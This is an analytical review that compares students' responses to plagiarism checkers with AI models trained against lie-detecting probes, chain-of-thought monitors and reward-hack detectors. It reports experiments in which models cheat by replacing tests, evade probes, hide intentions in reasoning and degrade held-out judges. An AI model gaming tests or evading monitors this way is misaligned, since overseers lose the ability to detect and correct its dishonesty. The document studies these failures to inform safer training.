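In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used on-policy training at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. One set of probes found doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and that score was part of the reward.

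Hallucinations fell by 58% with the full system running, including a step that picked the best of 32 corrections. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Its answers still contained about 63 checkable claims each, so it did not achieve this by claiming less.

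Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of evasion. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could improve its score only by writing something different, not by changing its own internals. They conclude that good corrections were easier to learn than evasion, which is the condition Nanda had set, but they accept that more training could reverse this. Another likely reason for the lack of evasion is that nothing else in their reward favoured hallucination. The evidence is a little weaker because the same outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results. If Gemini made the same error in both tasks, the evaluation would not reveal it.

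*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similar success with reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. Training with a frozen probe reduced such reasoning, and afterwards the probe still separated it perfectly from genuine reasoning on one set of coding problems. The labels for this check came from making the model answer early, not from the probe.

When the rewards do conflict, adding a probe's score directly to them can teach evasion. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found this on coding tasks where models could cheat. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough penalty from the probe prevented evasion in that study. How training uses the score may also matter. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that a probe stays largely reliable if training uses its score without backpropagating through the probe.

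### What the laboratories do

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues (2025) had argued for this kind of restraint in *CoT Monitoring*, after finding that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally broken this policy with some released models, but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear decline in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees, and its author estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed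 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. Anthropic had made the same mistake with Claude Mythos Preview.

The policy also allows some training on reasoning. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, a model first learns to imitate examples in which another copy reasons about the relevant safety rules. A judge then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. In the original version, the judge could not see the reasoning, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that even when the reasoning is hidden from the judge, rewarding safe-looking answers can make the reasoning look safer too while the behaviour is still bad.

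Cundy and Gleave expect developers to start using lie detectors for labelling to save money. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor to check the result. Developers may be reluctant to follow the advice on training methods, because on-policy methods generally produce more capable models than DPO, which is off-policy, and developers of reasoning models have been using ever weaker KL penalties.

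## Whether to show the verdict, hide it or keep it out of training

Universities that use text-matching software have to decide whether students may see its report before they hand in a final version, since the report can help a student either correct a mistake or hide it. AI developers face a similar choice with lie detectors, which they can use in training or save for a final check.

### Letting students check their drafts

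Several British universities let students see the report on their drafts. The London School of Economics requires departments that set essays to show students their report on at least one practice assignment a year. Queen Mary University of London's *Supporting Students* advises staff to hide the report on final submissions, because students can no longer act on it and it may only make them anxious. According to the University of Reading's *What is Draft Coach?*, students can run three private checks on each document, and Turnitin does not store the drafts.

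The University of Illinois' *Re-Thinking Plagiarism Detection* (2021) describes a writing course whose instructor thought most of her students' plagiarism was unintentional. Her team added "Check Yourself" links to every assignment so that students could run plagiarism-detection software and correct their errors before submitting. Plagiarism reportedly fell significantly and students were more satisfied, but the account has no figures or comparison class. The links may also have contributed little, because at the same time the team began spelling out its expectations in every assignment, teaching students to interpret the software's report, and reviewing unscored drafts.

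A draft report can teach students to cite, but the score gives them a reason to reword instead. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has 300 matched words, 100 of them copied without acknowledgement. If the student puts those 100 words in quotation marks and cites the source, the essay is no longer plagiarised, but the score stays at 15% unless someone sets the software to ignore quotations. Rewording them without citing the source lowers the score to 10%, even though the essay is still plagiarised. The University of Copenhagen reports that some worried students even left out references, which can also lower the score because reference lists often match other documents.

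In *The Moral Hazards of Using Turnitin as a Learning Tool*, Pavelich (2020) opposes giving students the tool that professors judge them with. He also argues that doing so encourages students to see an original paper as the goal of a class, when the paper is only a way to assess what they understand. His objection is strongest when students read the report without a teacher. Davis and Carroll (2009), in *Formative feedback within plagiarism education*, describe individual tutorials in which international students in Britain went through the report on a draft with a teacher. Over three years, the drafts improved in citation and paraphrasing and relied less on a few sources. These measures are better than a similarity score because rewording alone would not produce correct citations. Some students would probably have improved with practice anyway.

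Such tutorials are expensive. *Text comparison software for students* reports that when the Open University investigated software for its roughly 260,000 students, it needed something that would teach them with few staff and not become a "quick check" tool.

### What the comparisons show

The best experiment would give a random half of a class reports on their drafts, tell everyone that the software will check the final version, and have readers who know the sources judge the essays. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

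Stapleton (2011) compared two equivalent classes, only one of which knew that Turnitin would check the final version. The class that did not know had significantly more matching text, near copies and intentional plagiarism. If the class that knew had mainly responded by rewording lightly, it should have had more near copies. This is some evidence of real deterrence, but it comes from only two classes, and Youmans found no effect from a similar warning.

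Turnitin followed similarity scores over students' first five papers. Students with a high score on the first paper scored significantly lower on the second. Students whose first paper had too little matching text, because it lacked quotations or references, also seemed to correct this by the second. Turnitin presents these changes as lasting effects of its product, but unusually high and unusually low scores both tend to move towards the average on the next attempt, even if nobody has learned anything. For example, a student's first topic might have required many quotations. Later papers would also stay closer to the average, so the fact that the changes lasted doesn't rule out this explanation.

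Programming courses offer more useful comparisons. *Software Framework for Mitigating Programming Plagiarism and Collusion* (Karnalim, 2026) describes a system that sends students a report after each program they submit. If the program closely resembles someone else's, the system warns the student without identifying the other person. If it doesn't, the system superficially disguises part of the student's own code and shows how similar the two versions still are, so honest students also learn what a checker would notice.

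Karnalim compared 163 students with and without the system and found that those who used it knew more about plagiarism and were less likely to commit it. In a second comparison of 202 students, reports limited to matches of at least eight program statements seemed to work better than reports that included matches of only two. Short matches often occur by chance, so a copier who sees that everyone has them has less reason to worry. A third version, tested with 240 students, awarded game points for unique programs submitted early. It increased students' engagement, but it also directly rewarded them for low similarity scores.

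*Educating Students about Programming Plagiarism and Collusion via Formative Feedback* (2022) evaluated a similar system over two semesters. Students whose programs matched others had to explain the similarity and resubmit. Students who used the system submitted programs that were less similar to one another, even in program flow, the order in which a program's parts run. Renaming variables or changing the layout cannot explain this difference, because neither affects the flow. Students either copied less or restructured what they copied, which was hard for beginners to do by hand. This is fairly good evidence that showing students the verdict can reduce copying, although the quasi-experiments did not assign students at random, and flagged students may have reworked copied programs before resubmitting.

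Students' opinions of text-matching software are less helpful, because a student could value it for teaching citation or for showing which sentences to reword. Bailey and Challen (2015), in *Student perceptions of the value of Turnitin text-matching software*, invited 748 final-year students to check several drafts, monitored their use of the software and asked what they thought of it.

Teachers could learn more by comparing each draft with the final version. They could count how often a student added a citation to a highlighted passage and how often the student only reworded it. They could also look at copied passages that the report missed. A student who had learned the rule, and wasn't just working through the highlights, would fix some of those too. A later essay written without draft checks would show whether the habit lasted.

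### Rewarding a pass and discarding a failure

An AI developer who keeps a detector out of training can still use its verdict to discard models that fail. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. With 1,000 models, the numbers are:

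| | Trained | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so a developer who keeps the first model to pass has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead rewards each model for passing during training, and the test is easy to get round, nearly all 1,000 models will pass. Only 100 of them will be aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

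The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% depends on how training changes the models. MacDermott calls a test easy to get round when a small change to a misaligned model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, turns a failure into a pass. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that this isn't enough to predict the outcome. If the rest of the training already gives misaligned models that fail the test ten more units of reward than those that pass, an extra unit for passing will make little difference. If the rest of the training rewards both almost equally, the extra unit could push many misaligned models into passing. The outcome also depends on whether training could reach a nearby aligned model instead.

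Discarding models is expensive. Only 18% pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that does. That comes to about $56 billion if each run costs $10 billion, as in the same post. Discarding also works badly when the test is weak. In MacDermott's less hopeful case, 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%.

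The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. An average of 10% still work, but if the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that it is aligned falls to 35%, because some model will eventually pass even when none of the ideas work. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is only 19%, because the failures are evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who looks only at the final pass ignores that evidence.

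### How selection turns into training

In MacDermott's example, the developer picks ideas at random and uses the test only to decide whether to keep the model. Real developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score possible. MacDermott accepts that this can fit a model to the test, but says that in practice it is much less of a problem than training on the test directly. One reason is that a single verdict on a finished model gives a developer far less information than a reward on every answer gives the training process.

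The effect can still be large if developers choose between methods by how often their models pass. Suppose that two methods each produce 10% aligned models, and 90% of those pass. Among the misaligned models, 10% pass with the first method and 50% with the second, perhaps because the second makes them better at sounding honest. The overall pass rates are 18% and 54%, so the second method looks three times as good. But only one in six of its passing models is aligned, compared with half for the first. The developers have chosen the method that was better at fooling the test, even though nobody rewarded a model for passing. A writing department that kept whichever teaching method gave the lowest similarity scores could make the same mistake.

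*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* nevertheless recommends learning from failed runs, because a good test can show which ideas to abandon. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly says that detectors are useful for trying out remedies, or even as something to train against, and that more robust detectors are more useful. Both are right that a developer who never learns from failed runs wastes most of the information in them. But the developer needs some other test to find out whether a higher pass rate comes from more aligned models or from more convincing misaligned ones.

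### How much the blind spots overlap

A second detector helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the developer in MacDermott's example has two tests, each as accurate as the original. The table shows the chance that a model that passes both is aligned, assuming that training against a test leads every misaligned model to pass it and makes no more models aligned.

| Use of the two tests | Independent blind spots | Identical blind spots |
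|---|---|---|
| Hold out both | 90% | 50% |
| Train against one, hold out the other | 50% | 10% |
| Train against both | 10% | 10% |

On these assumptions, training against a test either hurts or makes no difference. But training might also make some models honest. If the tests' blind spots are independent, training against one test would work as well as holding out both if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. The developer would also discard fewer models, since only about one in eleven would pass both held-out tests.

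*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that whether a detector was held out is partly a matter of degree. A new probe that is very similar to the one used in training may have lost much of its value before anyone uses it.

The disagreement between Schoen and Nanda about held-out detectors depends partly on this overlap. Replying to Schoen under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda suggests that if training breaks one probe, probes for other concepts may still work, and so may activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's internals). He also guesses that the purpose of the training matters, and that using internals to discourage clumsy code should harm a lie detector less than using them to discourage deception.

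Nanda's examples make it plausible that some detectors would keep working, but a developer has to know which ones. Researchers can run two detectors on the same known lies and count how many both miss. Even if the detectors share few misses, that may change, because training can produce lies unlike any in the sample. Detectors with low correlation can also fail together, as Pangram and GPTZero did when both missed nearly all the text from a rewriting service. A better experiment would train a model against one detector, then measure how well each of the others caught the remaining misbehaviour.

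### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda prefers a frozen probe to one that developers keep retraining, a preference that depends on how training makes a model evade a probe. A probe detects a particular pattern in a model's internals. Training may change how the model represents a lie so that the old probe no longer detects it, but the lie may still leave a pattern that a new probe, fitted to the finished model, could detect.

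If developers instead retrain the probe every hundred steps, it detects the new pattern and training penalizes that one too. The model keeps changing until it either stops lying or represents its lies in a way that such probes can't detect.

A commenter on Nanda's post found his preference inconsistent. If a developer accepts the risk of training against a probe once, and a new probe still works afterwards, the next round seems to carry much the same risk. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on the model to become impossible to probe at all. Even if the risk of making the lies permanently unreadable stayed at, say, 2% per round, it would reach 87% over 100 rounds. The commenter's argument is stronger if the model becomes honest early, because it would then have little dishonesty left to hide in later rounds.

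The experiments with language models offer some support for what Nanda says about frozen probes. The frozen probe in *Drop the Act* kept working, and Cundy and Gleave's probe still scored many evasive lies far above truthful answers. Neither experiment tested repeated retraining. Nanda lists as an open question whether he could fit a working probe after training against a frozen one.

The discussion under his post also mentions reward models as a possible precedent. A reward model is much like a probe attached to a network's last layer, and developers have trained against reward models for years without obvious harm to their ability to study a model's internals. But a reward model is usually a separate network that scores the finished answer, so the model in training cannot raise its score just by changing its internals, as it could with a probe on them.

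## How far students predict the behaviour of trained models

The plagiarism record suggests five predictions for a model trained against a fixed classifier. Most of the results for models existed before these predictions were made, so a match shows only that the comparison between students and models fits those results.

| What happened with students | Prediction for models | Experiments on models |
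|---|---|---|
| Matched text fell after checkers arrived | The flagged behaviour declines | Supported, unless the penalty is light |
| Some students reworded, translated or bought work | Some dishonesty moves to forms the detector misses | Supported with weak detectors, mostly contradicted with an accurate one |
| Automatic tools defeated code checkers that had been adequate | Cheaper disguise can break an adequate detector | Supported with a mediocre detector |
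| Anxious students added needless citations and reworded harmless text | Honest behaviour becomes distorted | Partly supported |
| A tutorial reduced plagiarism, while a warning in another trial did not | Teaching the rule can work where a warning fails | Supported for instructions, untested in training |

### How the predictions fared

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests for its code. Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in all ten runs. They then subtracted points when a detector flagged an answer. The detector was either a probe or a judge, which is a second language model that reads the answer.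 Even with this penalty, most runs ended in cheating.

When the penalty was small or rare, the model cheated without first learning to evade the detector. The first prediction therefore holds only if the penalty for being flagged is large and frequent enough to matter. Students likewise have little reason to hide plagiarism when their teachers treat it lightly.

With larger penalties, some of the cheating became harder to detect. When trained against a probe, the model first shifted to kinds of cheating that the probe had always recognised poorly. Later its internals also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's internals. In three runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Training against one detector can therefore make held-out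 detectors much less useful too.

Cundy and Gleave also found evasion with weak probes, but the model they trained against a 95% probe lied less than the original. Most of its dishonesty disappeared instead of shifting to lies the probe missed. Surveys of students at Western Sydney University likewise found no large shift from copying to handing in other people's work, though they could have missed a small one.

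Testing the third prediction requires keeping the detector the same while making disguise easier. Cundy and Gleave came close to this when they weakened the KL penalty in training against a mediocre probe, and lying rose sharply. The match isn't exact, because weakening the penalty makes every change in behaviour easier, including a change towards honesty.

A detector's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors with equal or higher initial accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a detector's consistent errors, but not random ones. By the same reasoning, a university that interviews a random fifth of its students gives them no pattern to exploit, even though it misses most of the cheating.

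The evidence on honest behaviour is mixed. When Wong and colleagues used their heaviest penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Models trained against artificial detectors that made more random errors were also worse at programming after training. False alarms may have discouraged good answers, but those models also cheated more, so they would have had less practice at solving problems. A closer counterpart of the Danish student's 80 to 90 footnotes would be a model that fills honest answers with needless caveats. Testing for that would mean tracking honest answers separately during training.

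The best evidence for the fifth prediction comes from models that researchers instructed but did not train. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 small programming tasks. In each task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or editing the tests. In half the attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change.

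Across the five models in the original plan, the warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The response also varied by model. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the warning and 26 of 60 with it. Qwen3.7-Plus cheated about equally often either way, but detection came up in its reasoning in 62% of its cheating attempts with the warning and 17% without.

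Ozer and Nti then replaced the warning with a short instruction that the specification took priority over the tests. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, although five of them had cheated in 88% of comparable earlier attempts. This resembles the contrast between the tutorial and the warning, but many students were ignorant of the rules, whereas the models had identified the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts. The instruction resolved that conflict. It also told the models that they could leave the test failing and report the problem, which made honesty easier. A student who learned that an unfinished but honest essay could pass would also have less reason to copy.

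The first two predictions follow from Goodhart's law even without evidence from students. That evidence is more useful for the other three, which concern the effort disguise takes, the harm to honest work and the value of a clear rule. None of the five covers how accurate a detector has to be.

### Many attempts and no fear

A student might write 30 essays in a degree. In the programming experiment, each training run scored 400 batches of 256 answers, or 102,400 in all. If one attempt in a thousand contains a working disguise by chance, the student has about a 3% chance of producing one during the degree, while the model would produce about a hundred in a run. Training also makes the disguise more common each time it earns a high reward.

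*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two each appear 49% of the time, and the better of these has the higher reward. The third appears 2% of the time and has the worst quality but the highest reward, 0.64 against 0.62 for the best response. Anyone checking ordinary responses would mostly see the first two and conclude that the reward measured quality well.

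*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a score for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the surface score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of true quality stayed near zero. Few students would keep adjusting their style for that long with so little improvement in the quality of their work.

A student may also stay honest throughout a degree for fear of a penalty that nobody in the class has ever received. But training changes a model only in response to scored answers. If the model never cheats during training, penalties for cheating affect it only through false alarms. Kimi K3 did respond to a threat in its instructions, but it had learned to respond to instructions in earlier training.

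### The market as a closer match

Essay mills and rewriting services resemble training more closely than a single student does, because they can keep using any method that gets past the detector. One company says it has sold 70,000 essays, which is close to the number of answers in one of those training runs. These businesses also spread successful methods to customers who would never have found them themselves.

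But a mill gets less feedback from each sale than a model in training gets from each answer. The university gives its verdict to the student, who may not tell the mill unless something goes wrong. Mills can also make money without fooling a university, because they get paid even when an essay misses the grade the buyer ordered, as happened in the British mystery-shopping exercise.

Sağlam and Schmid tested a tool that disguises copied C++ programs. It resembles a trained model more closely than students do, because it had access to the checker's score while it worked and the risk of being caught could not deter it.

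Evasion should increase gradually as detectors get worse if each student has to work out a disguise alone, but it could increase suddenly if a market can sell one good method to everybody. In the lie-detector experiments, lying rose gradually with off-policy training but jumped with on-policy training. On-policy training may therefore be more like a market, although good data on how quickly disguises spread among students are hard to find.

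### Detectors that change

Turnitin also updates its detector, so a trick that worked for one class of students can fail for the next. A detector frozen during a training run does not improve in this way, so the evidence from students may understate how much evasion such a detector allows.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that when a classifier and the people it classifies update at very different speeds, the slower side in effect moves first and the other side responds. For example, if a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by fitting their messages to the current filter. If it changes every few hours and they rewrite their messages once a week, they do better to plan for how the filter will react.

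Students mostly face a filter that changes slowly, because plagiarism software changes little during a term. A model would too, even if its probe were retrained every hundred steps, because the model would change a hundred times between probe updates. Ordinary training also rewards whatever passes the current probe, regardless of whether it would pass the next one. The model may still become hard to probe, but through repeated pressure rather than foresight.

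AI developers have methods similar to Turnitin's updates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) mentions one that retrains the reward model on judgements of the latest version of the main model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model while an "auditor" learned to recognise the resulting exploits. An auditor trained on one type of task also helped to suppress exploits on others. But a model trained to exploit the reward on programming tasks became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for sycophancy. New weaknesses may therefore appear outside the area a developer is watching.

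### Norms and the KL penalty

Most students believe that cheating is wrong before they encounter a plagiarism checker. A KL penalty towards an honest model plays a partly similar role, because it penalises dishonesty even when the detector misses it. Unlike a norm against cheating, however, it discourages all changes to the model's behaviour, including improvements.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment closer to teaching a norm early. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned by imitating examples, some of which contained cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples beforehand, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. But an honest start isn't always enough. In the programming experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model did not cheat at first and training included a KL penalty, yet every run without a detector ended in cheating. The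 scarcity of honest rewards on hard problems may explain part of the difference.

Where the penalty applies may also matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports on a KL penalty applied only to how the model predicts the words of the task, not to its answers. On three tasks, cheating stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training. The experiments suggest that a model learns to cheat partly by changing how it represents the task. This is loosely similar to a student starting to see an essay as a way to get a low similarity score.

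### When a scoring rule produces real effort

Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for situations in which people change their behaviour because they know how someone will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) modelled this as a game between one player who chooses the rule and another who responds to it. It treated the response as gaming and looked for rules that stay accurate despite it.

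Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked instead when a rule can get people to put in the right kind of effort. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both, or cheat, which takes a different form for each. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one of them. The student has 12 hours:

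| Use of the 12 hours | Test | Homework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Cheat on the test only | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Divide the time between both kinds of cheating | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Cheating raises either score faster, but studying gives the highest total when both scores count equally. If the teacher counted only the test, cheating would earn 36 points and studying would earn 24.

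Now let an hour of cheating add 5 points. The student can match the 24 points on each score with 4.8 hours of each kind of cheating, which leaves 2.4 hours to raise the scores further. No way of weighting the two scores can make studying the best choice. More generally, the teacher can get the student to spend all the time studying only if

(points from studying ÷ points from cheating, on the test) + (the same ratio for homework) ≥ 1

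With 3 points for cheating, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33. With 5 points, it is 0.8. The general theorem covers any number of activities and scores. If a student can replace the desired effort with other activities that take less time and keep every score at least as high, no rule that rewards higher scores can induce that effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough to induce it.

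The theorem supports training against several different detectors, since honest work can satisfy all of them at once while each disguise has to be learned separately. It also shows that this approach fails when a single disguise works against all the detectors. If one kind of cheating added 3 points to both scores, for example, it would beat studying under every weighting. The rewriting service that defeated both Pangram and GPTZero was a disguise of this sort, and so was the cheating that fooled judges it had not been trained against.

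The same trade-off appears in the programming experiment. Working code earned 3.5 points, code that merely ran earned 0.5, and a penalty took away 3. Against a detector with 10% random errors, Wong and colleagues put the average reward for cheating at 0.8 points and for an honest attempt at about 1.25, given that the model solved around 35% of the problems:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

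At the model's initial success rate of 20%, an honest attempt would have earned only 0.8, no more than cheating. The same detector can therefore become adequate if the model gets better at solving problems honestly. On easier problems, 49% of which the model could solve at the start, only 60% of runs without a detector ended in cheating.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed two small models that first tried to rewrite the tests, failed, and turned to solving the problems. When honest solutions earned too little reward, the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a different way that worked. With easier problems, one of the models stayed honest. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A student who copies badly, is caught and then struggles with the next essay may be similarly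 tempted to copy again.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit trained models badly. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the student a limited number of hours and a fixed return on each activity. A model doesn't need more time to produce a disguised lie, which may be no longer than an honest answer. The main obstacle to disguise is that the model rarely produces it at first, and each reward makes it more likely. The theorem also assumes that the student finds the best use of the hours, but training can stop well short of the best policy, as it did with the honest models in the lie-detector experiments.

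The teacher in the example also knows how much each activity adds to each score, while a developer may not know that a particular disguise exists. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the related assumption that people fully understand the rule that judges them. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) offers an exception for repeated tests. If people can move up or down through several levels over time, a rule may encourage real improvement in the long run even when gaming takes less effort on each test.

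### Telling improvement from gaming

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement by what happens to the quality the judge cares about:

improvement = average quality after people adapt − average quality before

A rule counts as encouraging improvement if it raises the average quality of the work, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Suppose a teacher notices that good essays cite many sources and starts giving marks for longer bibliographies. Students can respond by reading more or by padding the list. If four students in a class of 20 read more and improve their essays by five marks each, while the other 16 pad, average quality rises by one mark. The rule then counts as encouraging improvement, even though most of the class gamed it.

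A rule that rewards students for listing more sources can lead to better essays if reading is the easiest way to find sources to list, because the reading improves the essay even though the longer list does not. Miller and colleagues show with a similar example that a judge can sometimes encourage improvement by rewarding something that does not cause it.

Their main result is that finding such rules is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Anyone who could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or tell when none exists, could use that ability to work out which feature causes the other in every directly linked pair. Past essays alone generally can't settle this, because they show that long bibliographies and good essays go together but not what would happen if students lengthened their bibliographies. The teacher would need an experiment or outside knowledge. *Gaming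 Helps!* (2020) describes another way to learn, by watching how people adapt. If bibliographies double in length and someone who judges the essays separately finds them no better, the teacher learns that length was the wrong thing to reward.

A lie-detecting probe raises the same problem, because developers fit it to patterns that accompany lies but may not cause them. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, lying fell with the 95% probe and rose with the 57% probe, so by the definition above only the 95% probe encouraged improvement. However, the labellers' preference for undetected lies contributed to the rise, so the comparison does not isolate the probe's effect.

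Miller and colleagues assume that people respond almost optimally to known costs, which is as doubtful for training as it was in the classroom example. They also assume that the causes stay the same while people adapt. This is reasonable for the bibliography, because padding it does not change how reading affects an essay. But training changes the network that connects a lie to the pattern a probe detects, so a developer who had correctly identified a cause of lying before training would have to check it again afterwards.

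How much the connection changes may depend on whether the detector is part of the reward. Wu and Tang found that the pattern for taking shortcuts was almost the same before and after two models learned to cheat, with a similarity of at least 0.99 out of 1. Nobody was penalising the pattern, so training gave the models no incentive to hide it. Wong and colleagues did penalise answers that a probe flagged. On the same text, the probe then scored the trained model's internals 0.24 lower on average than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
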